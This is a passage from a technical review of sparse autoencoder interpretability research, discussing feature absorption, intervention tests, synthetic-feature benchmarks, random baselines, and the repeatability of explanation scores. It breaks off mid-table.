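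On layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 features, Tree SAEs had about as little splitting and absorption as Matryoshka SAEs, and they reconstructed the activations better than both Matryoshka and Top-K SAEs. Cao and colleagues report that the main drawback is a larger number of dead features, which never fire. Their algorithm periodically moves dead features to parents that need more children, but the problem remains. Requiring an active parent for every active child also uses up part of the sparsity budget. The matching pursuit SAE, another design in the same comparison, had the best reconstruction but more splitting and absorption than Top-K, so better reconstruction alone does not show that a method has solved these problems.

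Cao and colleagues also show that hierarchies are easy to misidentify. Researchers often call one feature the parent of another if it is active whenever the other is. By this test, a feature for times such as "today" and "morning" counted as the parent of a feature for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time feature fired weakly on those words. Cao and colleagues therefore also require both features' decoder directions to align with a probe trained to detect the child's concept.

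### Whether any dictionary has the right units

All these remedies assume that there is a correct set of features to recover. The artificial data has such a set, but a language model may not. For example, one could regard "starts with L" as the true unit, which the SAE has split in two, or regard the uppercase and lowercase versions as the true units, which a narrower SAE would have merged.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAEs find a canonical set of units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that can't be broken down further. They moved features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some could replace similar features that the smaller SAE already had. Others improved its performance when added, which showed that the smaller SAE was incomplete because it had lacked the information these features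 captured.

A larger SAE has a different problem in that many of its features can be combinations of simpler ones. Leask and colleagues found this by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The simpler features often resembled those of a smaller SAE. In an example from earlier work on meta-SAEs, a feature for "Einstein" broke down into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

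These results make it unlikely that some intermediate dictionary size is exactly right, because widening the dictionary adds both new information and finer versions of existing features. But they don't show that language models have no canonical units, and Leask and colleagues leave open the possibility that a different method could find them. Some of the compound features may be products of SAE training, since the "starts with E" component is what absorption would add to a feature for "Einstein".

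How a dictionary is trained affects how much its features overlap. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the average cosine similarity between a feature's decoder direction and its closest neighbour was 0.33 for BatchTopK, 0.19 for Matryoshka and 0.10 for C²R. They interpret low values as a sign that features can't be broken down further, but a dictionary with a feature for red triangles and no separate features for red things or for triangles could also have a low value.

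Leask and colleagues advise choosing a dictionary size that suits the task. A narrower or denser SAE will have less absorption, so it is better for catching every word that starts with S. Distinguishing "L" from "l" requires an SAE wide or sparse enough to have split them into separate features.

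## Whether a unit with one trigger has one effect

A feature with one trigger can have two effects because of absorption, as when the feature for "short" also writes that the word starts with S. A unit can also have several effects because later layers use one concept for several purposes. If a feature represents only that a city is in France, the model may use it to predict the city's language, currency and continent. Switching the feature off could change all three predictions, even though it fires on and writes only one concept.

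Researchers can switch a unit off to test whether the model's output on a given input depended on it. They can also scale its activation up to see what effects the unit can have, though perhaps at a strength that never occurs naturally. Or they can replace its activation with the value it had on a different input, which keeps the activation realistic and lets them predict a specific new answer.

### Good explanations of units with little effect

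*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* applied swaps to the GPT-2 XL neurons that GPT-4 had explained in 2023. It first checked the explanations of 300 neurons with simulation scores of at least 0.8. On average, 64% of the phrases that fit an explanation activated the neuron, and 50% of the phrases that activated the neuron fit its explanation.

The researchers then chose tasks that depend on one concept, such as completing "The year after 2023 is". As the model processed this prompt, they set selected neurons to the values they have when the prompt says 2000. If those neurons represent the year, the model should answer 2001. They swapped groups of neurons whose explanations mentioned the concept, starting with those that had the highest simulation scores. On most tasks, this worked about as well as swapping random neurons, except when the explanations were about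 numbers.

Selecting neurons by how closely their activity tracked the relevant words worked far better. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the causal effect. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough. This is weak evidence of polysemanticity, because a monosemantic neuron would also fail the test if hundreds of others carried the same information.

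Paulo and colleagues instead scored descriptions of a feature's effect. A language model reads text written with and without the intervention, and the score is the average increase in the log probability it assigns to the description $z$:

$$S=\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z\mid \text{text with intervention})-\log p(z\mid \text{ordinary text})\big].$$

If the intervention raises the description's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the score is ln 10, or about 2.3. A strong enough intervention makes any model repeat itself, and repetition is easy to describe, so Paulo and colleagues compare interventions that change the next-token predictions by the same average amount.

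On Gemma 2 9B, features of a trained SAE scored higher than those of a randomly initialised one, and real descriptions scored higher than randomly reassigned ones. The scores correlated slightly negatively with fuzzing scores, which suggests that the feature for words about reputation is not an isolated case. But a high score doesn't require a feature to have a single effect, since its description can name two.

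### Describing a unit by its output

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, proposed two ways to describe a unit without looking at what activates it. The first takes the direction $v$ that the unit writes and computes

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v),$$

where LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns its last activations into a score for each token. An explainer model then describes the unit from the 50 tokens that it promotes most and the 50 that it suppresses most. The second method raises the unit's activation on 32 random prompts and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores change most.

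In one example, a feature fires on text about business competition and promotes words about war. Together, the trigger and effect suggest a feature for trade wars, bidding wars and similar conflicts. They differ, but the feature may still represent one concept.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether a description captured a unit's effect by having the model continue prompts such as "I think" while they amplified the unit. They did the same with two random units, adjusting the amplification so that all three changed the model's predictions by similar amounts. A judge then picked which of the three sets of texts matched the description, with a one in three chance of being right by guessing. For SAE features in the main activation stream of Gemma-2-2B, descriptions based on activating inputs passed 49% of the time, compared with 56.5% and 55% for the two output-based methods. Input-based descriptions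 were generally better at predicting what activates a unit, and combining both kinds of evidence usually gave the best results.

The researchers also compared input-based and output-based descriptions of 100 Gemma Scope features by hand. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23% the output was a more general version of the trigger. The remaining 13% had no clear relation, though that figure may be too high because some descriptions are vague enough to hide a connection.

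### Three tests of selective change

Karvonen and colleagues included three tests in SAEBench that reward an intervention for changing its target while leaving other things alone. RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) uses facts about cities and Nobel laureates. To make the model believe that Paris is in Japan, for example, the test proceeds as follows:

1. It encodes the activation vectors for "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE.
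2. It learns which features to copy from Tokyo to Paris, using 7,000 training examples that reward changing the country and preserving other attributes.
3. It decodes the altered features, puts the result back into the model and lets the model complete a prompt.
4. On 3,000 separate examples, it measures how often the chosen attribute changes and how often the others survive, such as French remaining the language of Paris.

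The score is the average of the last two measurements. Copying nothing would score about 0.5, because it would preserve almost everything without changing anything. A method that also learns its own directions scored 0.87, which Karvonen and colleagues use as a practical upper limit.

RAVEL can penalise a monosemantic feature. The attributes for cities are country, continent and language. If a later layer infers the continent from the country, changing Paris's country to Japan should also change its continent to Asia, and the test would count this as a side effect. A high score shows that the learned selection of features can change one attribute selectively, but the selection can contain many features, so the score doesn't show that each one has only one effect.

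Targeted probe perturbation uses texts with several labels, such as biographies of accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers. Karvonen and colleagues train a probe for each profession and find the features that contribute most to it, usually taking 20. They set the features for one profession to zero and measure the accuracy of all five probes. If $A_j$ is the original accuracy of probe $j$ and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after removing the features for profession $i$, the score is

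$$\operatorname*{mean}_{i=j}(A_j-A_{i,j})-\operatorname*{mean}_{i\ne j}(A_j-A_{i,j}).$$

If deletion lowers the targeted probe's accuracy by 25 percentage points and the other probes' accuracy by 2, the score is 0.23. The published formula has the opposite sign, which would give successful deletions a negative score.

Spurious correlation removal starts with a deliberately biased classifier. Its training biographies include only male professors and female nurses, so it learns to use gender as well as profession. Karvonen and colleagues train another probe to detect gender, delete the features that contribute most to it, and test the biased classifier on a balanced set that also has female professors and male nurses. The score is

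$$\frac{A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{ideal}}-A_{\text{before}}},$$

where $A_{\text{ideal}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If deletion raises accuracy from 60% to 75% and the ideal is 95%, the score is 0.43.

These two tests measure how deletion changes the information available to a classifier. They don't run the rest of the language model, whereas RAVEL measures what the model then writes. Like other scores based on labels, they also miss side effects on unlabelled concepts.

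At the usual levels of sparsity, Matryoshka SAEs did best on all three tests. For most other designs, wider dictionaries got better automated interpretability scores but did worse at removing spurious correlations. Feature splitting could explain both results. If gender is spread over 100 narrow features, each may be easy to explain, but deleting 20 will leave most of the gender information in place.

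### Monosemanticity scores and the results of interventions

Fereidouni and colleagues tested whether their separability score, which measures how differently a unit responds to labelled concepts, predicts how selectively a concept can be suppressed. They suppressed one concept at a time, such as sports news, and subtracted the average fall in accuracy on the other concepts from the fall on the target. Full masking zeroes the units that are most active for the concept. Four partial methods reduce activations less drastically. The one they propose multiplies an activation $x$ by $1-p(c\mid x)$, where $p(c\mid x)$ is the estimated probability that $x$ came from the target concept $c$, so an activation with a 10% chance of coming from sports news is reduced by 10%.

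The table averages their Gemma-2-2B results over five datasets and, for partial suppression, over the four methods.

| Units | L0 | Separability | Selective fall, partial | Selective fall, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | – | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| SAE, 16k | 285 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| SAE, 16k | 116 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| SAE, 65k | 197 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| SAE, 65k | 93 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

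Partial suppression was about three times as selective in the SAEs as in the neurons. Across both language models and all datasets, separability correlated at 0.77 with the selectivity of partial suppression and at 0.66 with that of full masking. But these correlations partly reflect the large gap between neurons and SAEs and differences between datasets. Among the four Gemma SAEs, compared within each dataset, the correlations were about 0.3 for partial suppression and 0.7 for full masking. Partial methods may work around overlapping responses that full masking cannot, which would make separability matter less for them.

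Fereidouni and colleagues also excluded features that fire on less than 10% of a concept's inputs from their interventions, although the separability score averages over rare features too. They intervened just before the model computes its next-token scores, so no later layer could turn one change into several. Selectivity among labelled concepts did not guarantee fluent text. In DeepSeek-R1, their partial method raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by an average of 0.13 with neurons and 3.5 with SAE features.

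Filus and Pokuciński ran a deletion test on 18 SAEs for each of three image models. They trained a classifier on the SAE features to recognise 100 kinds of object, then deleted the features with the largest weights for one kind and measured how much accuracy fell on that kind. They did not use the monosemanticity scores to choose which features to delete. They then correlated each SAE's average monosemanticity score with its average loss of accuracy.

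| Image model | Features deleted | Tversky score | MonoSemanticity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| CLIP | 1 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| BLIP2 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| CLIP | 4 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| CLIP | 32 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

Sparsity could account for much of this. When only ten features are active per image, each tends to contribute more to the classifier's decision, so deleting one does more damage. The minimum Tversky score is also higher with so few active features. The test did not control for sparsity. It also did not measure accuracy on the other 99 kinds of object, so a feature that detects both parrots and rulers could count as a success if deleting it caused a large loss on parrots. The correlations therefore reflect how much a deletion affects its target, not whether it affects anything else.

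Gupta and Kumar tested the clusters behind their Polysemanticity Index by changing images instead of activations. For ten high-scoring channels, they replaced the image patch that most activated the channel. A patch from the same cluster raised activation by 0.15 relative to the channel's typical range, while patches from another of the channel's clusters, or from an unrelated neuron, lowered it. Putting a matching patch elsewhere in the image barely changed activation at the original position, and altering a different region, as a further control, did not raise it either.

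These controls show that the content and position of a patch affect the channel. The researchers measured nothing after the channel, so the controls don't test its effects. The fall with patches from another cluster is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the channel responds to both clusters. Without low-scoring channels for comparison, the experiment can't show that the index predicts anything about interventions.

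The evidence supports using these scores to predict that SAE features will allow more selective interventions than neurons, but it is much weaker for using them to choose between SAEs. These three studies did not test whether a high-scoring feature has cleaner effects than a low-scoring feature in the same SAE, and comparisons of individual features give little reason to expect this. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) studied steering, which means changing a model's output by changing a feature's activation. It found that features whose activations match the tokens they promote were relatively poor for steering, while features whose promoted tokens matched their actual effect on the model's text worked significantly better.

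### When an intervention fails

An intervention with no effect is poor evidence of polysemanticity. The researcher may have chosen a feature that detects the concept without influencing the output, or only one of several features that carry it. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the features whose activity best tracks a behaviour was not the best way to steer it. Features with directions similar to a probe for the behaviour often steered comparably well, and the paper suggests adding such split features to the selection.

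The intervention may also be too weak. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) increased the steering strength until a feature had a measurable effect. In a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of the features tested at layer 20 had no measurable effect at any strength tested, compared with 46% at layer 36. Polysemanticity alone probably does not explain this difference, since the study found that steering generally takes more strength in deeper layers.

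Unwanted effects are better evidence, but researchers still have to rule out other causes. If they changed 20 features at once, each may have had only one effect, so they need to repeat the test with single features. They also need to keep activations within the feature's normal range, because extreme values can disrupt unrelated predictions. If deleting one feature at its normal strength impairs predictions about Arabic in texts that don't mention car prices, and about car prices in texts without Arabic, the feature serves two unrelated concepts. If deleting a feature changes both the country and the continent that the model gives for a city, the model may be correctly inferring the continent from the country.

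## Tests on synthetic features and random baselines

Interventions can reveal a feature's side effects, but researchers cannot compare the feature with a language model's true concepts because nobody knows what those are. Researchers can instead build artificial activations from directions they chose and check whether an SAE finds those directions. They can also randomize part of the SAE or the language model and check whether the result scores well, which would be suspicious.

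### Hiding 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-dimensional activation vectors from 3,200 ground-truth features, each with a random direction. The features switched on and off independently, with an average of 20 active per input. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 features and an L0 of 20, so the dictionaries were neither too narrow nor too sparse. Setting L0 correctly matters because, in the smaller synthetic tests of *Sparse but Wrong*, an SAE with too low an L0 mixed concepts and still had a lower error than the correct dictionary.

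When every feature fired equally often, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. In the BatchTopK SAE, only 3 of the 3,200 ground-truth features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any decoder direction. A Top-K SAE recovered 99.9% of the features, so the data contained enough information to find them. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that Top-K succeeded because it fixes the number of active features on every input, which allows fewer alternative solutions.

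Most of the BatchTopK SAE's decoder directions must therefore have been blends of ground-truth features, unless many of them duplicated the same three directions. A decoder direction whose cosine similarity with every ground-truth feature is below 0.8 contributes at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 to Mencattini and colleagues' measure $P$.

Blends can reconstruct this well partly because there are 3,200 directions in only 100 dimensions. For any vector, the closest of 3,200 random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.35. Subtracting the part of the vector along that direction removes 0.35², or about 12%, of its squared length. If each of 20 such steps removed 12% of what was left, only 8% would remain. Later steps would remove a somewhat smaller share, and an SAE's encoder selects features less effectively than this. Still, a random dictionary could probably explain more than 67% of the variance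 with a good enough selection procedure, so explaining 67% is weak evidence that a dictionary is right.

In a second experiment, some features fired on one input in 16 and others on one in about 316,000, which is closer to the uneven rates researchers see in practice. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Top-K recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

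These percentages give a very rare feature the same weight as a common one. With these firing rates, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. The Top-K SAE may therefore have missed few of the firings on a typical input, while the other three had no matching direction for close to half of them. This difference did not show up in explained variance.

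Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that real concepts are correlated, unlike their features, and argue that more realistic data would only be harder. But their data is also unusually hard because its features point in more similar directions. A ground-truth feature and its nearest neighbour have a cosine similarity of about 0.36 in their 100 dimensions, but it would be about 0.09 in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions with the same ratio of features to dimensions. We therefore can't use the failure on synthetic data to estimate what share of a real model's concepts an SAE misses.

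### A benchmark with hierarchy and correlation

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger and less crowded test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The average similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour is about 0.15. They estimate that a billion features would produce the same similarity in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also included the conditions that cause absorption and hedging. About two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which a child can fire only if its parent does and siblings never fire together. For example, "dog" and "bird" both imply "animal", but nothing is both a dog and a bird. Other correlations link features across the whole set. On average, 34 features are active. They recommend testing SAEs with only 4,096 features, because they expect SAEs on real language models to also have fewer features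 than there are concepts.

The benchmark has two measures of recovery. The first, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), is an average of cosine similarities. It pairs each dictionary direction $d_i$ with a different ground-truth direction $v_\ell$, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity:

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{1}{\min(m,n)}\sum_{(i,\ell)\ \text{paired}}|\cos(d_i,v_\ell)| ,$$

where $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of dictionary and ground-truth features. Suppose there are two ground-truth features at right angles and both dictionary features point at the first. One of them has to be paired with the second, so the MCC is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. The measure $P$ would give this dictionary a perfect score.

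The other measure treats each dictionary feature as a detector of the ground-truth feature closest to it in direction and averages the F1 scores. This reveals features that have the right direction but activate on the wrong inputs.

Absorption can lower both measures. In the earlier parent-and-child example, the parent's feature has exactly the right direction but does not fire in the fifth of cases where the child is present, so its F1 is 0.89. The child's feature fires at exactly the right times, but its direction has a similarity of only 0.71 with the child concept.

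Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 of the five designs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained, despite poor reconstruction. Their F1 peaked at about 0.88. Classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs failed to separate.

Matching pursuit SAEs showed the opposite pattern, with the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1. They pick features one at a time by finding the direction that best matches the activation vector, subtracting that part and repeating the search on the remainder. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which makes the features overlap more. Explained variance then fell for the other designs but rose for matching pursuit, even though its recovery of the true features got worse.

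The calculation for random directions suggests that chance matches explain this. The best match among 4,096 random directions removes about 1% of a vector's squared length in 1,536 dimensions and about 5% in 256. A procedure that searches carefully for a match at every step can use these closer chance matches without having learned the right directions.

The choice of L0 also mattered here. Raising it from 15 to 45 improved recall but lowered precision. The SAE's L0 should be below the true average of 34 active features, because the SAE has room for only a quarter of all the features. For a real model, both the true average and the total number of features are unknown.

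The ranking of designs is less settled. Korznikov and colleagues ran four designs on the same benchmark and found that Top-K, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had not included, recovered the features best. For Top-K, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest match was 0.64 at an L0 of 20 and 0.83 at 100. Matryoshka came last, at 0.31 and 0.38. The two studies used different measures and training settings, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that many Matryoshka features died at low L0. In Korznikov and colleagues' eight runs, ranking the SAEs by explained variance gave almost the same order as ranking them by recovery. Reconstruction can therefore be a useful guide when comparing some designs, but it can mislead when the comparison includes a design like matching pursuit.

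### Which scores agree with the known features

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used this synthetic data to check the scores in SAEBench. He tested 35 SAEs (five designs at seven levels of sparsity) on artificial versions of three SAEBench scores. One probing task, for example, is to detect whether feature 1,347 is active on an input. Other tasks combine features, because a human concept such as "the letter L" may correspond to separate features for the capital and lowercase forms.

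The table shows the rank correlation between each score and the two measures of recovery. Probing here uses single ground-truth features common enough for the SAE to have room for them. The other two scores are the deletion tests from SAEBench.

| Score | Dictionary features used or deleted | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-sparse probing | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| k-sparse probing | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
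| Targeted probe perturbation | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Probing did best overall. As a negative control, Chanin also probed for features that were probably too rare for the SAE to represent. With one dictionary feature, the correlation with MCC was close to zero, as it should be. However, probing can't distinguish good SAEs from very good ones. With 16 features, almost every SAE had an accuracy above 99%, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

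The weaker correlation with F1 matters more for polysemanticity. Chanin points out that a probe can set its own threshold, so it can exclude weak activations on the wrong inputs. A feature that fires strongly on Arabic text and weakly on car prices could therefore score well on probing for Arabic, while F1 would count every activation on car prices as a false positive.

Targeted probe perturbation had almost no relation to MCC at the standard setting of ten deletions. It was more closely related to MCC when the targets were features too rare for the SAE to represent, which suggests it measured something other than the quality of the SAE's own features.

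Spurious correlation removal looks reasonable with ten deletions, but with 500, better SAEs scored lower. Even with ten, a perfect dictionary, built from the true directions and activations, scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This is probably because a perfect dictionary needs only one deletion to remove a single feature, so the other nine remove something else. When Chanin changed how often or how strongly the synthetic features fired, the correlation between the ten-deletion score and MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, although each check used only five trained SAEs.

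Chanin recommends against using either deletion test. That removes some of the support for Matryoshka SAEs, which did best on both tests in SAEBench. But Matryoshka SAEs also recovered features well in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, which is independent evidence for them.

Chanin could not test explanation scores or RAVEL this way because the synthetic features have no text to explain and no language model to edit. Random baselines are the next best test for these scores.

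### SAEs trained on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on randomized versions of Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version was the model before any training. In two others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either everywhere or everywhere except the embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input and output). As a control, they gave a trained model fresh noise in place of every input token, so a repeated token got a different vector each time.

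Llama 3.1 70B then explained 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers scored the explanations by fuzzing, in which a judge checks marked tokens. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower. Bricken and colleagues had also found that explanation scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one. The scores can therefore sometimes reflect training, but the difference shrinks in larger models, where researchers need it most.

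The likely explanation is simple. A random network still receives the same vector each time the same token appears, and multiplying by a random matrix $W$ preserves the structure that an SAE looks for. If an activation vector is a sum of concept directions, $x=\sum_i c_i v_i$, then

$$Wx=\sum_i c_i\,(Wv_i),$$

which is the same sum with new directions. The SAE can learn these directions and end up with features for individual tokens. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, but Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that these may make the activations even easier to reconstruct sparsely.

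One feature from a randomised model fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". It responds to a single token, so by Ait Hou and Hwa's reasoning about word forms it can count as monosemantic. If the judge recognises the pattern, a high score is correct. Heap and colleagues concede that an SAE may accurately describe the simple computation that a random network performs. Their result is thus strong evidence against treating a high score as proof that the model has *learned* a concept, but much weaker evidence against treating it as a sign that a feature responds to one thing, since many features of a random network may do so.

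To find a difference that the scores missed, Heap and colleagues measured how widely a feature's activity is spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t .$$

A feature that fires only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that divides its activity equally among eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy increased from layer to layer in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts, but stayed low in the random models.

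High entropy alone is not a good sign, because a feature that fires on eight unrelated tokens also has 3 bits of entropy, and the noise control had consistently high entropy. Unlike the random versions, the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model had some features with both high entropy and a high explanation score. In the random versions, scores tended to fall as entropy rose.

Heap and colleagues also compared good and bad SAEs on a billion-parameter model. Reducing the dictionary from 64 times the layer's width to twice its width, and the number of active features from 32 to 4, clearly damaged reconstruction but had little effect on explanation scores. This can happen because a small set of easily described features can get a high average score while leaving most of the activations unexplained.

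### SAEs with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues took the opposite approach, keeping the trained language model and making part of the SAE random. Their main tests used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with 73,728 features. They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** every feature writes a fixed random direction, and the encoder learns when to use it.
- **Frozen encoder:** every feature detects a fixed random direction, and training adjusts only its threshold and what it writes.
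- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The paper's abstract reports that the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and RAVEL, which tests whether one fact about an entity can be edited while preserving others (0.73 against 0.72). But no single baseline achieved all three scores. The interpretability and RAVEL scores come from the soft-frozen decoder, which scored only 0.66 on probing. The probing score comes from a fully frozen decoder, which scored 0.55 on RAVEL. Korznikov and colleagues drew that decoder's random directions to match the spread of the real activations, so the directions carried some information about the data.

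Across three SAE positions in two language models, the trained SAE was significantly better in 41 of the 60 comparisons on probing and RAVEL, so "match" is also too strong a word for the results as a whole.

Some of the ties come from tests that could barely have shown a difference. On RAVEL, the trained SAEs scored 0.51 on layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and 0.53 on Llama 3 8B, while a method that changes nothing would score about 0.5. One baseline on Llama 3 8B explained 0% of the variance and still scored 0.485. For probing, a sensible comparison is with ordinary neurons, which scored 0.65 on layer 12 in Karvonen and colleagues' tests. If the two set-ups are comparable, the trained SAE improved on neurons by 0.07 and the soft-frozen one by only 0.01.

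#### What a random decoder can test

The interpretability result is harder to dismiss because the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.87 or 0.88, far above the 0.5 expected by chance. GPT-4o mini explained 200 features from each SAE and judged 100 texts per feature, half of which activated the feature.

Neither explanation scores nor probing depends on a feature's decoder direction. Chanin demonstrated this by shuffling the decoder directions of a trained Gemma Scope SAE, so that each feature fired on the same inputs but had another feature's direction. Chanin also built an SAE with random weights and a threshold that gave it the same L0 as the trained SAE.

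| Score | Trained | Shuffled decoder | All random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, five features | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Explanation score | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling had no effect on probing or explanation scores but sharply lowered the RAVEL score. The fully random SAE did worse than the trained one on all three measures and on the two deletion tests. Its explanation score of 0.694 is slightly below the 0.71 that a judge would get on SAEBench's 14 texts by always answering that the feature doesn't fire. Its probing score of 0.744 is more misleading, because a reader could easily mistake it for that of a weak but useful SAE.

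These two scores therefore measure the encoder, which can still learn when the decoder is frozen. In Korznikov and colleagues' baselines, the encoder had about 170 million adjustable weights, so its features could respond to single concepts even though their decoder directions were random. Korznikov and colleagues call these features monosemantic. That may often be true of what activates them, but a high explanation score is not enough to establish it. The experiment does show that an SAE can get a high explanation score without having learned meaningful decoder directions.

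The frozen encoder is the better test of what activates a feature. It did noticeably worse, but about 30% of its features still scored above 0.7 on interpretability, a substantial share for random directions. Each feature in an SAE of this size fires on about 0.2% of tokens on average, and the few inputs that lie furthest along any direction are likely to have something in common. As with Heap and colleagues' random models, some of these features may really respond to one kind of input.

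#### How much a soft-frozen direction can learn

RAVEL does depend on the decoder, so the soft-frozen SAE's score of 0.73 needs a different explanation. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that a given concept lies within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 starting directions is below 1 in 10³¹⁵. They conclude that the SAE must work by combining nearly random directions.

A feature that must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction can still learn a great deal about a concept, although it can't point exactly at it. A unit vector with a component of 0.8 along its starting direction can have a component of $\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=0.6$ along any direction perpendicular to the starting one. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given concept, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02. Training can therefore raise the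 similarity from about 0.02 to about 0.6.

Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits, which lets us check this objection. The table shows their BatchTopK results, with the size of the free component added.

| Minimum similarity to start | Free component | Explained variance | Probing | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
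| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit | – | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise that RAVEL changes little between limits of 0.8 and 0.95. But in the top row, allowing a free component of just 0.31 accounts for about three quarters of the difference in RAVEL between the frozen decoder and the ordinary SAE, and for more than 60% of the difference in explained variance. A small learned component therefore seems to produce most of the difference, which supports the objection. Probing shows no such pattern, as expected, because its score does not depend on the decoder.

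In the same data, though, an SAE whose decoder directions are mostly random can score as well on RAVEL as one that learns them freely, so a high score does not show that each feature writes one concept. RAVEL also learns which features to copy, and a suitable combination may produce a clean edit even if each feature writes a lot of noise.

Ordinary SAEs may also stay close to their starting points for some time. After 5% of training, one JumpReLU SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, but most of its decoder directions were still close to where they began. Karvonen and colleagues found that many SAEBench scores came close to their final values in the first tenth of training. Researchers can't use a score that levels off this early to judge whether further training is improving the individual directions.

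Korznikov and colleagues found that frozen Top-K SAEs also stayed competitive on Gemma-2-2B, and concluded that Top-K's success on synthetic data was an artefact of the simple set-up. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the Gemma-2-2B comparison relies on scores that, by their own argument, cannot show whether an SAE has found the true features.

They present their findings as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not of SAEs in general, and recommend that anyone proposing a new design train all three baselines and report the gap on each score. The right baseline depends on the claim. To show that features respond to single concepts, researchers need to compare the SAE with a frozen-encoder baseline, and to support a claim about what features write, they need a frozen-decoder baseline. To show that the language model learned the concepts, they also need an SAE trained on a version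 of that model with random weights.

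## How reproducible the explanation scores are

A gap in explanation scores between an SAE and a random baseline means little if two measurements of the same SAE can differ by as much. Scores can vary between measurements because they depend on which texts the explainer and the judge see, which model writes the explanation, and how that model words it.

### Scoring the same features twice

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures repeatability as the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

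$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the features' long-run average scores, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance among repeated scores of the same feature. By a common convention, an ICC above 0.75 is good and one below 0.5 is poor.

Suppose features A, B and C score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in a first run, for an average of 0.6. The table shows three possible second runs and the ICC between each and the first run.

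| Second run | A | B | C | Average | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.96 |
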